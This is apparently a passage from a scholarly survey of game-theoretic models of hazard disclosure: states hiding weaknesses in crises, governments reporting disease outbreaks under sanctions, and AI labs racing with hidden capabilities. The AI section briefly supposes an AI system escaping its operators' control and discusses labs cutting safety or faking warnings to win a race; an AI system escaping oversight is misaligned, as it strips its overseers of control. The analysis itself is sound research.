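Lindsey shows why states may refuse to give proof even when doing so takes no money or effort. Proof could help an opponent that might otherwise defend the wrong place or prepare for the wrong attack. Suppose again that states split the savings from peace evenly once B knows A's strength. If opening the base to B would lower a healthy A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45, A opens it and settles for 0.45, which is better than the 0.4 it expects from a war. If the visit would lower its chance to 0.35, A would rather keep the base closed and fight. So a closed base, like Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, proves little.

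The same effect makes some admissions much more damaging. If B learned which radar had failed and could attack through the gap, a weakened A's chance of winning might fall from 0.4 to 0.25. B would then offer 0.15, and the admission would leave A worse off by 0.25 instead of 0.1.

Fearon's main historical example of misjudged strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't persuade Russia of this with words alone, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

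Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that private information about strength often decides such cases. If it did, leaders who saw a rival refuse to back down should sometimes conclude that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear example of this, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight.

### Pretending to be weak

A state may also want to look weaker than it is. In late 1950, American commanders in Korea believed they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country by marching them over mountain roads and hiding them during the day. The United Nations forces began an offensive on November 24, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it. The secrecy is puzzling because an open deployment might have stopped the American advance without a battle.

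Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) uses a model to explain why a strong state might hide its strength. The state makes a demand, and its opponent accepts or rejects it. An opponent that rejects the demand can also pay for extra military preparations before the war starts. A strong state wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain, but weak if they fight. In some equilibria, a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one.

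Unexpectedly, a strong A feigns weakness less often when surprise gives it a larger advantage. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, B gives up 0.05 units of payoff to prepare, and preparing lowers a weak A's chance of winning by only 0.02. If preparing would lower a strong A's chance by 0.1, a strong A feigns weakness 60% of the time. If it would lower that chance by 0.2, a strong A does so only 20% of the time. When being caught unprepared is more dangerous, B prepares even if it is fairly sure that A is weak, so a strong A has less to gain by fooling it.

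By analogy, an undamaged A might encourage a rumor that an accident had crippled it, or even report an accident that never happened. If A could otherwise settle for 0.5, the trick is worthwhile only if surprise raises its chance of winning above 0.6. B usually has good reason to believe an admission that hurts A, but it should be more careful if A makes the admission during a crisis and would benefit from B lowering its guard.

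Slantchev suggests that open democracies may be at a disadvantage in crises because they find it harder to conceal how willing they are to fight. A government whose newspapers would soon report a disabled weapon has a similar problem after an accident. In the fishing dispute, it gets 0.3 instead of the 0.4 it could have had. But its openness helps when nothing has gone wrong, because B has less reason to suspect a hidden accident and provoke a war.

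### Keeping a rival guessing

A may also want B to stay unsure of A's strength. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a small power that can invest in advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The small power can refuse inspections that would reveal without error whether it is armed. One type of big power, the opportunist, attacks if it knows the small power is unarmed but holds back if it thinks the small power may be armed. The paper's term for this effect, "deterrence by doubt", comes from a history of the Iraq war. Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

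Unraveling can fail in this model because a small power that proved it was armed might look like the kind of state that would share its weapons with terrorists, which could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent. The model therefore has one equilibrium in which everyone learns what the small power has and another in which nobody does.

Baliga and Sjöström find that ambiguity can be better for both sides, because a state protected by doubt has less need to arm. Applied to accidents, their argument suggests that requiring states to report disabled weapons could backfire. Suppose faults disable A's missiles 30% of the time, and B attacks only if it thinks they are more likely to be broken than working. Without reports, B never attacks. If A had to report every fault, B would attack 30% of the time. A loses 1 if attacked, so it would spend 0.1 on a second missile force to prevent this, and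 B would face a better-armed rival. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a state that turns out to be armed, which an inspection would have prevented.

States can create this kind of uncertainty even when they start with no secrets. In Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, two states choose how much to invest in their forces before they bargain. Each has reasons to keep the other uncertain about the amount, although this creates a risk of war. The logic is similar to the inspection games. If B were certain that A kept spare radars, B would offer A good terms whether or not the radars existed, so A could save money by not buying them. If B were certain that A had none, A might gain by buying some.

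Meirowitz and Sartori use this result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger. The result also means that B's estimate of the chance of a disabling accident depends partly on A's choices, since A decides how many spares to keep and how well to maintain its equipment, and may hide both.

A second rival complicates the choice further. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a nation with two possible attackers, one tempted by its weakness and the other alarmed by its growing strength. An accident report that calmed the alarmed rival could encourage the other to attack.

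### Which accidents weaken A

An accident lowers A's bargaining power only if it changes what A could expect from a war.

| Accident | A's chance of winning | What A loses in the dispute by admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault grounds a type of missile | Lower until A fixes the fault | 0.1 in the example |
| An intruder breaches a military network | Lower, and lower still if B learns the way in | More than 0.1 if B can use the same route |
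| A civilian chemical plant burns down | Almost unchanged | Almost nothing |
| A pathogen threatens both armies equally | Unchanged | Nothing if the states split the savings from peace |

The last row needs some care. If an epidemic raised the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.15 for each side, the settlements that a healthy A and B both prefer to war would range from 0.35 to 0.65 instead of 0.4 to 0.6, with the midpoint still at 0.5. A loses by admitting the hazard only if B can dictate the terms, because B would then offer 0.35 instead of 0.4. An escaped pathogen is also unlikely to threaten both sides equally at first. A's soldiers may fall ill weeks before B's, and a warning would be most useful during those weeks.

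For accidents that do weaken A, research on secret military strengths offers some guidance. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long find that a state is more likely to reveal a hidden capability if the state could replace it and the rival may not be able to develop countermeasures. Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), illustrates the danger of exposure. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviet Union, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

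Both tests apply in reverse to a hidden weakness. A can admit the weakness more safely if it has a substitute for whatever failed, and if it can repair the fault before B can exploit it. One broken radar among ten passes the first test. A software flaw that B could attack within hours, but that A needs a month to fix, fails the second. The reversal isn't perfect, because showing a strength can deter a rival, while admitting a weakness doesn't improve A's bargaining position. Any gain to A from admitting it has to come from something else, such as B's help or precautions.

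B may also already know about the weakness, for example from tapping A's laboratory, and keep quiet. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including the control of nuclear forces. Green and Long think the United States kept the program secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the flaws it relied on fairly easily. If A tells B about a breached network and B was the intruder, B learns that A has found the breach.

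As with technical secrets, A can sometimes leave the weakness out of its warning. After an accident on a nuclear submarine, A could tell B which waters to avoid without saying how many other submarines it had recalled to port. Holmes makes a similar point about strengths in a 2020 review of Green and Long's article, writing that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works.

### Reporting after the repair

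Many weaknesses are temporary. Once A has repaired its missiles, its chance of winning is 0.5 again, and B has to offer 0.4 even if it learns about the earlier fault. The fear of looking weak therefore justifies delaying disclosure, but not permanent secrecy. If A still says nothing years after the repair, it must have another reason, such as avoiding blame or protecting a design.

Even the delay may seem unnecessary when no dispute is under way. If a serious dispute arises once in twenty years and the repair takes a month, the chance of a dispute arising during the repair is about 0.4%. A's expected loss from reporting immediately would then be less than a thousandth of what is at stake.

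That calculation assumes that A's weakness wouldn't lead B to start a dispute. Fearon's other explanation for war, the inability to trust a settlement, shows why it might. Suppose an accident cuts A's chance of winning to 0.2, but only for a year. Each state values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now, and the winner of a war would keep everything for good. If B attacks now, it expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the total value. If it waits, it can get at most everything this year and 0.6 in each later year, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. A would promise B more in later years to avoid the war, but after the repair it would have no reason to keep the promise. Admitting a grave but temporary weakness early could therefore provoke an attack.

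A late report can still help B avoid the same fault in its own equipment, but it can't protect B from a hazard that is already spreading. A notification regime could therefore require an immediate report on any danger to others and a later one on what failed and why.

The timing of the second report can reveal a weakness. Suppose half of A's accidents are crippling, and A gives full details of the others at once. When B receives a first report without details, it knows that A is weak and offers 0.3. If A instead withholds the details of every accident for the same six months, B puts the chance that A is weak at 50% after the first report, which is below 2/3, so it offers 0.4. The delay has to be the same for all accidents and long enough for most repairs. If more than two-thirds of the accidents covered by the first report were crippling, B would offer 0.3 even with a uniform delay.

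B also needs a way to check that the repair has worked, because a state that was still weak would claim to have recovered. A test launch could show that a missile works, but there may be no equally simple test for a computer network. The regime would also have to treat a second report within the six months as on time. If B imposed the full penalty for concealment on every late report, A would have little reason to send one after the repair.

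## Reporting disease outbreaks under threat of sanctions (from 2006)

In 1991 Peru reported an outbreak of cholera, and its South American neighbors immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) cite the case in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, which models why governments hide outbreaks. A 2006 version has the same title, and the article was published in 2011 as *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*.

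This model and a later one by the political scientist Zoe Ge are the most developed theories of how states report hazards. They describe governments directly, not by analogy with sellers or cartels. But those governments are trading partners, so applying the results to rivals, or to accidents other than disease outbreaks, is still an inference.

### When a government reports

The game's three players are a source country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency.

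1. WHO may offer to pay for some of the source country's disease surveillance. The country decides how much to spend itself.
2. An outbreak, meaning a few infections in one place, may occur. The more the country and WHO have spent on surveillance, the more likely the country is to detect it.
3. If the country detects an outbreak, it decides whether to report it.
4. After a report, WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose sanctions, such as import bans, that cost the country S. (This is separate from the severity, s.)
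5. The outbreak either dies out or becomes an epidemic, which costs the country y and may spread abroad.

Let p(0) be the chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic without help, and p(c) the chance with help. A silent country expects to lose p(0)y, and a country that reports expects to lose p(c)y + S. It therefore reports if

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)]y.

Suppose help cuts the risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 0.1, and the country would lose 100 in an epidemic. It loses 30 on average if it stays silent and 10 plus the sanctions, S, if it reports, so it reports when S is at most 20. In the basic accident game, A warned B only to avoid a penalty, but here a country may report even if nobody would punish its silence, because it wants the help.

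By this condition, Peru should have reported only if it expected that help would prevent greater losses than sanctions would cause. It may not have foreseen the bans, or it may have known that it couldn't hide a cholera epidemic. It also had a legal duty, since cholera was one of only three diseases that countries then had to report.

The same comparison determines how hard a country looks for outbreaks. If the chance of an outbreak is 10% and sanctions would cost 5, finding one is worth 20 − 5 = 15, so perfect surveillance is worth 1.5 on average. If sanctions would cost 15, it is worth only 0.5. Above 20, the country gains nothing by looking, because it wouldn't report what it found. (A real government would still look in order to treat its own people, but the model gives it no medical resources of its own.)

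WHO and the trading partners can't encourage reporting by promising light sanctions, because once a country has reported an outbreak, the partners want to protect themselves. They also ignore what their sanctions cost the source country. Suppose a ban costs each side 10 in lost trade and spares the partners an expected loss of 12 from disease. The partners impose it, although the two sides together lose 20 to save 12. Making the partners count the source country's losses would lower the sanctions, but Malani and Laxminarayan find that it would also raise the expected number of deaths after a report, because sanctions slow the spread of the disease.

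Promises might be more believable if the players expected to meet again. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023), a conference abstract, repeats this kind of game endlessly and finds countries more willing to report truthfully than in a single round.

### Why punishment comes too late

The 2006 version also considers punishing countries that hide outbreaks. WHO can prove concealment only after the outbreak has become an epidemic. By then the country has lost many lives, and its partners have already cut trade to protect themselves, so sanctions would add little to its losses. Governments may also be unwilling to punish a country in the middle of an epidemic.

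WHO could instead offer development aid in advance and withdraw it from any country that concealed an outbreak. It would also have to pay countries without outbreaks, and few officials would want to cut off aid to a country full of sick people. In the accident game, B could always add a penalty, F, to the loss from the accident. But if B discovers accidents only when they turn into disasters, F may be close to zero for the worst of them.

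Paying for surveillance doesn't solve the problem either. An extra dollar from WHO usually replaces one the country would have spent, and it doesn't change what the country gains by reporting. If WHO insisted on seeing the test results in return, a country that preferred to keep outbreaks secret would have a reason to spend less on looking for them.

### Sanctions on countries that have reported nothing

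Trading partners sometimes restrict trade with a country that has reported no outbreak, for fear that it has missed or hidden one. Malani and Laxminarayan call these restrictions preemptive sanctions. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries to keep out bird flu. Consumers can have the same effect without a government order. People in France ate 20% less poultry in 2006 before anyone had found the virus there. Tourism fell throughout Africa after an Ebola outbreak in a few countries, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

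Such measures look like a reason for countries to distrust the whole system, but the model implies that they encourage reporting. If silence costs a country R in preemptive sanctions, reporting replaces R with S, and the condition becomes

S − R ≤ [p(0) − p(c)]y.

If reporting an outbreak brings sanctions of S = 30 and help worth 20, a country under no preemptive sanctions stays silent. If it already faces preemptive sanctions of R = 12, reporting adds only 18 in sanctions, which is less than the help is worth, so the country reports. Preemptive sanctions also make surveillance more worthwhile, since a country that finds and reports an outbreak no longer faces R.

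R has the same effect as B's suspicion of a silent state in the earlier models. Partners choose R by weighing lost trade against the danger of an unreported outbreak. In the example, where help cuts the risk of an epidemic to a third, they set R below S as long as they think the chance that a silent country has an outbreak is less than one in three.

However, the loss R from preemptive sanctions falls mostly on countries with no outbreak to report. If one country in ten has an outbreak and reports it, the other nine each lose 12, so the average loss is 10.8 per country. The average gain from medical help is only 2, a tenth of 20. Preemptive sanctions of this size make sense only if they prevent much larger losses abroad.

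Some of the examples also fit the argument imperfectly. American beef exports fell by 80% in 2003 after a case of mad cow disease, and Malani and Laxminarayan count this as a preemptive sanction because nobody in the United States had caught the disease. But the sanctions followed a report about cattle. Such sanctions might encourage a country to report human cases, since it has already lost the trade, but they might also teach other countries to hide sick animals. If B sanctioned A for admitting near misses, A would have less to lose by reporting a real accident, but it might stop reporting near misses.

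Preemptive sanctions also give countries without an outbreak a reason to seek inspection. A government can easily fake negative test results by testing people it knows are healthy, so its reports are weak evidence. WHO could audit the country's surveillance and confirm that there was no outbreak.

Suppose four countries have outbreak risks of 2%, 6%, 12% and 20%, which only they know. Their partners impose preemptive sanctions that match the average risk, 10%. An audited country faces sanctions only if the auditors find an outbreak, so the countries at 2% and 6% accept audits. The average risk of the other two is 16%, so the partners raise their sanctions and the country at 12% accepts an audit too, while the country at 20% still refuses.

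This is unraveling again, but here an outsider supplies the proof of safety that accident-free states lacked in the earlier models. The scheme needs auditors whom everyone trusts, and enough of them to visit many countries. WHO lacks the staff and money for this, according to the 2006 version.

### Why better tests can reduce reporting

Malani and Laxminarayan show that a test that misses fewer infections can make a government less willing to share the results. A positive result from a more accurate test is more alarming, so trading partners respond to a report with heavier sanctions. The absence of a report becomes more reassuring, so they ease the sanctions they impose preemptively. Both changes give the government more reason to stay silent.

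In an illustration based on their model, outbreaks occur 20% of the time. Help is worth 20 if the outbreak is real and nothing if the test was wrong. The partners impose sanctions equal to 22 times the probability they assign to an outbreak.

| | Older test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outbreaks it detects | 70% | 95% |
| Share of outbreak-free cases it clears | 85% | 95% |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 54% | 83% |
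| Sanctions after a report (S) | 11.8 | 18.2 |
| Sanctions after silence (R), if countries report every positive result | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Added sanctions from reporting (S − R) | 10.1 | 17.9 |
| Expected value of help | 10.8 | 16.5 |

With the older test, help is worth slightly more than the added sanctions, so countries report every positive result and the world learns of 70% of outbreaks. With the better test, the added sanctions exceed the value of help, so countries conceal some positive results. If they concealed all of them, silence would become suspicious again, so in equilibrium they hide 28%. The world learns of 69% of outbreaks, slightly fewer than with the older test, although the better test detects 95%.

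Malani and Laxminarayan claim only that this can happen, since an accurate test also directs help to real outbreaks. In my table, if help were worth much more, reporting would be complete with either test. They also object to favoring tests that miss few infections over tests that raise few false alarms. A false alarm brings sanctions on a country that has no outbreak for WHO to treat, so reducing false alarms can make reporting more attractive.

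Rumors affect the decision differently because they spread whether or not the government wants them to. WHO follows news reports and online discussions and asks governments to verify what it finds. Of 40 rumors that one WHO office checked in early 2004, 31 were false. A rumor of an outbreak raises the sanctions on a silent country, which leaves it with less to lose by reporting. The 2006 version therefore argues that even false rumors have some benefit. The 2011 article claims only that informal surveillance is less likely than better testing to discourage disclosure.

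### What African governments reported

Two changes in the rules on meningitis let researchers test whether governments respond to such incentives. After an outbreak began during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported cases could make the journey harder for its citizens.

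Countries later had an incentive to report outbreaks rather than conceal them. After a large African epidemic in 1996, WHO set up a group to supply subsidized vaccines to countries that could show that weekly cases in a district had passed an epidemic threshold.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change. The study recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002. It used measles reports as a control, since neither change gave governments a new reason to report or hide measles.

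| Change in the yearly trend in the share of countries reporting | Saudi vaccine rule | Vaccine supply |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 percentage points | +6.2 percentage points |
| Measles | −1.6 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 (weakly significant) | +6.6 |

The evidence that vaccine supply increased reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule reduced it. The rule's estimated effect was larger in countries with Muslim populations, as one would expect, but the comparison group contained only six countries.

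Reporting fell mainly outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that Saudi officials wouldn't have believed a belt country that suddenly reported no cases. This agrees with the accident version of Dye's model, in which a state gains less protection from silence if its rival already expects accidents.

The 1996 program also introduced a standard method of reporting, which could have raised the reported numbers without any change in motives. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better methods should have helped most inside the belt, but reporting rose more outside it. They also warn that an observational study cannot prove causation. Still, reporting fell when it became costly and rose when it brought vaccines, as the model predicts.

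### When WHO can publish without consent

Until 2005, WHO needed the affected government's consent before it could warn other countries about an outbreak. China's slow confirmation of the SARS outbreak in 2003 gave governments an urgent reason to change this rule. In May 2005 they revised the International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 countries, and the new version took effect in June 2007. It widened the duty to report from a short list of diseases to any event that might become an international emergency. Article 10 lets WHO share information about an outbreak if the government won't cooperate and the risk is great enough.

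*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models how this power affects a government's decision. The government and WHO both know whether an outbreak is severe, but other countries don't. The government reports or stays silent, and WHO then decides whether to publish. Publishing against the government's wishes harms WHO, which depends on its members' cooperation. Finally, a group of powerful states chooses how much help to send, m, and how strict a travel or trade ban to impose, b.

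The government loses 1 from a severe outbreak that nobody else knows about. If others know, it loses 1 − m + b, because help reduces the loss by m and bans add b. It also suffers a small loss of reputation if it stays silent and WHO publishes.

How the powerful states respond depends on α, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they share in the affected country's losses through trade and political ties. An extra unit of help spares them 1 in disease spreading to them and α in disruption, so they increase help until its marginal cost, γm, equals 1 + α. An extra unit of bans also spares them 1, but causes them α in disruption, so they increase bans until λb equals 1 − α. This gives

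m = (1 + α)/γ and b = (1 − α)/λ.

The closer the ties, the more help a country gets and the weaker the bans against it.

Suppose first that WHO cannot publish. A silent government loses 1, so it reports unprompted only if m ≥ b:

(1 + α)/γ ≥ (1 − α)/λ

α ≥ (γ − λ)/(γ + λ).

The loss of reputation doesn't affect this threshold, because WHO stays silent when the government does and confirms what the government reports. Ge assumes that help is more expensive than bans, so γ is larger than λ and the threshold lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 4 and λ = 2, the threshold is 1/3.

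| | Isolated (α = 0.1) | At the threshold (α = 0.33) | Integrated (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help (m) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Bans (b) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Government's loss if others know | 1.18 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Government's loss if nobody else knows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| WHO publishes without consent if this costs it less than | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The isolated government would rather keep the outbreak secret. But if WHO is going to publish anyway, the government loses 1.18 whether or not it reports, and staying silent also damages its reputation. It therefore reports, although it gains nothing from other countries knowing. WHO is also most willing to override isolated governments, because the combined response of help and bans is largest for them and does the most to contain the disease.

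A tiny penalty is enough here because Ge assumes that WHO always detects a severe outbreak (d = 1 in the inspection condition). For the isolated government to report, the loss of reputation would have to be at least 0.175 if WHO detected half of hidden outbreaks, and about 1.6 if it detected one in ten. WHO's power to publish is therefore of little use without good sources of information.

The reform also leaves isolated countries worse off in the model. Before it, they could hide an outbreak and avoid bans, but afterwards other countries learn about the outbreak and respond with strict bans and little help.

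### Testing the model on outbreak reports

To test the prediction that the reform mainly affected isolated countries, Ge collected 2,874 reports from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a public series of notices, and counted them by country and year. The main data cover 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Countries averaged about one report per year, but 74% of country-years had none. Ge measured isolation by how differently a country voted from the United States in the UN General Assembly, and treated 2005 as the start of the reform.

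Reports from isolated countries rose relative to those from countries closer to the United States. The estimated size of the increase depends heavily on the statistical method. The last column applies each estimate to a country that is one standard deviation more isolated and would otherwise have had one report a year.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Estimated effect on log(1 + reports) | Reports a year instead of 1 |
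|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries and between years | 0.073 | 1.15 |
| The same, plus factors such as income and trade | 0.078 | 1.16 |
| Fixed country differences and those factors, with a separate time trend for each country instead of year effects | 0.261 | 1.60 |
| The same, with curved trends | 0.325 | 1.77 |

All four estimates are statistically significant. When Ge measured isolation only before the reform, so that the reform couldn't have influenced it, the two smaller estimates became weaker and one lost significance. The evidence that isolated countries reported more is good, but the size of the change is uncertain.

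The count could have risen because WHO had begun publishing without governments' consent, rather than because governments had become more open. To check this, Ge read the reports for signs of cooperation, such as a health ministry supplying the figures. Reports without such signs became rarer after 2005, and removing them left the result much the same. This fits the theory, in which WHO seldom needs to publish without consent because governments cooperate when they expect it to do so.

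Other checks support the explanation that governments were responding to the threat of bans. Some diseases pose a risk to travelers and so are more likely to lead to border closures, and the increase was larger for these than for diseases that routine vaccines prevent. Isolation from Britain, France and Germany had a similar effect to isolation from the United States, but isolation from China or Russia did not. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries politically distant from the United States and its allies also faced more travel bans.

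The notices are an imperfect record of what governments disclose. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* counts 242 reports from 2020 to 2023 and finds that WHO barely used the series for Covid-19 or the global mpox epidemic. Ge's main data end before 2020, but WHO's choice of what to publish could have changed in earlier years too.

### The rules since 2024

WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations again in 2024, adding a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States, the country at the center of Ge's analysis, rejected them and left WHO in January 2026.

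The member states also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. In the model, this exchange would raise the value of the help that follows a report, as the meningitis vaccines did.

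The annex is unfinished. In September, governments were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They now aim to complete the text for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In October 2026, the UN adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed (Arete News, *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen*, 2026).

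### If the partner is a rival

These models assume that other countries would rather contain a hazard than exploit it. WHO wants to save lives everywhere, and the trading partners impose sanctions to keep a disease out, even though they lose trade. Neither gains from the source country's misfortune, whereas B might gain from A's.

If B is a rival that benefits when A suffers, α is negative. Ge's model doesn't allow this, but if its formulas are extended to α = −0.5, with the same costs as before, help falls to 0.13 and bans rise to 0.75. A report would then raise A's loss from 1 to about 1.6, so A would stay silent unless someone else was likely to publish. No body has WHO's power to publish news of a military accident or a failure in a secret laboratory.

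Reporting is more likely if sanctions would hurt B badly. With γ = 2 and λ = 4, so that bans cost more than help, the threshold for reporting falls to −1/3. Two rivals that depend on each other's trade might therefore report some hazards even though each mildly welcomes the other's troubles.

Whether Malani and Laxminarayan's condition holds between rivals could also depend on the type of hazard. B has its own reasons to help A contain a virus that could cross the border, so the condition could hold. B has little reason to help if one of A's missiles explodes in its silo. If B offers no help, [p(0) − p(c)]y is zero, and A reports only if silence would bring sanctions at least as heavy as a report would.

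B may already restrict A's trade for strategic reasons. These restrictions resemble a large R, but they reduce A's loss from reporting only if they leave little room for new ones after a report. They also give A no reason to accept an audit, because a rival that wants to hold A back would keep them in place even if inspectors found nothing wrong.

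## AI races with hidden capabilities and doubted warnings (2016 to 2026)

When one of several rivals building the same dangerous technology reports an accident, the others may also learn who is ahead. Several models of AI races examine how such knowledge changes the risks that competitors take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

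Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the best performer wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

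With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Top capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little to gain from cutting safety, since it can't tell whether the cut would decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it then wins only against another weak team. If both capabilities are known, close races are the most dangerous, because the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the teams divided by e. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is safest, and that public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in some cases but not others.

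### When a report reveals who is ahead

The players become states in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, spoke only of "actors". The model also adds luck. If the two states' performances are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

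Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. States usually take more risks in a more decisive race, because cutting safety then raises their chance of winning by more.

Revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is low, but the order reverses at m = 6.

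In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the average chance of disaster is about 49% either way, but the chance varies widely between pairs of states. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2.

| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if each state knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0% |

Both states are worse off when the race turns out to be close. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.11, and the rival's from 0.06 to 0.01.

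An accident report could reveal capability in the same way. If A admits that an AI system escaped its operators' control, B learns that A has a system able to do that. If B had assumed that A was far behind, it may now cut its own safety work to stay ahead. A report of a setback can also lead B to cut safety work. If an accident destroyed enough of A's work to reduce its capability from 1.2 to 0.4, B, with a capability of 0.3, would learn that it could win the race. But if A was already behind, news of the setback could persuade B that it can be careful without losing its lead.

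Some accident reports reveal that a program exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. A frank warning would have exposed a biological weapons program that the Soviet Union had promised not to have.

These applications are inferences, because the only accident in the model is the disaster at the end and the states don't choose what to reveal. Both states are also equally informed in each setting, whereas only B would learn about its rival from a report by A.

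The historical evidence is suggestive at best, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the model and the countries differed in much besides secrecy. The Soviet Union revealed its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy made the missile race of the 1950s worse. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four.

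Nobody has measured m for AI, but officials' statements give some indication of what they believe. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of China: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). A government that believes this sees the race as decisive and losing it as very damaging. A report that reveals a close race does the most harm under those conditions.

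### Why a rival may ignore a true warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to modelling the choice between warning a rival and staying silent. Two competing AI laboratories each have a private early warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The evidence concerns a future danger, so the model does not include accidents that have already happened.

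One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that what a system does now depends on what it did before. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so the laboratories set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to bring about joint action.

A small game with invented numbers shows how such a trap can work. Suppose two rival laboratories have seen the same warning. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and running a safety project takes 5 points from a laboratory. If only one runs the project, the risk falls by a quarter, and that laboratory loses another 10 points to its rival by falling behind. If both run it, the risk disappears and neither falls behind.

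| Chance of catastrophe | What the laboratories do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Neither acts, and neither would gain from joint action |
| 5% to 20% | Neither acts, although both would gain from joint action |
| 20% to 60% | Each acts only if it expects the other to |
| Above 60% | Each acts whatever the other does |

At 40%, a laboratory expects to lose 40 if nobody acts, 45 if it acts alone and only 5 if both act. Two laboratories that are racing will therefore keep racing, while two that had already begun to act, perhaps after a more alarming warning, would continue to act on the same evidence.

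Usually only one laboratory has seen the evidence, and its rival has reason to doubt the warning. In this game, a laboratory that gives a false warning gains 10 if only its rival slows down. The ICML paper argues that this suspicion is an underappreciated cause of delay, because a race makes warnings of AI risk look manipulative. Cheap talk is weakened by the same problem, but here the laboratory has real evidence and can choose which parts to show.

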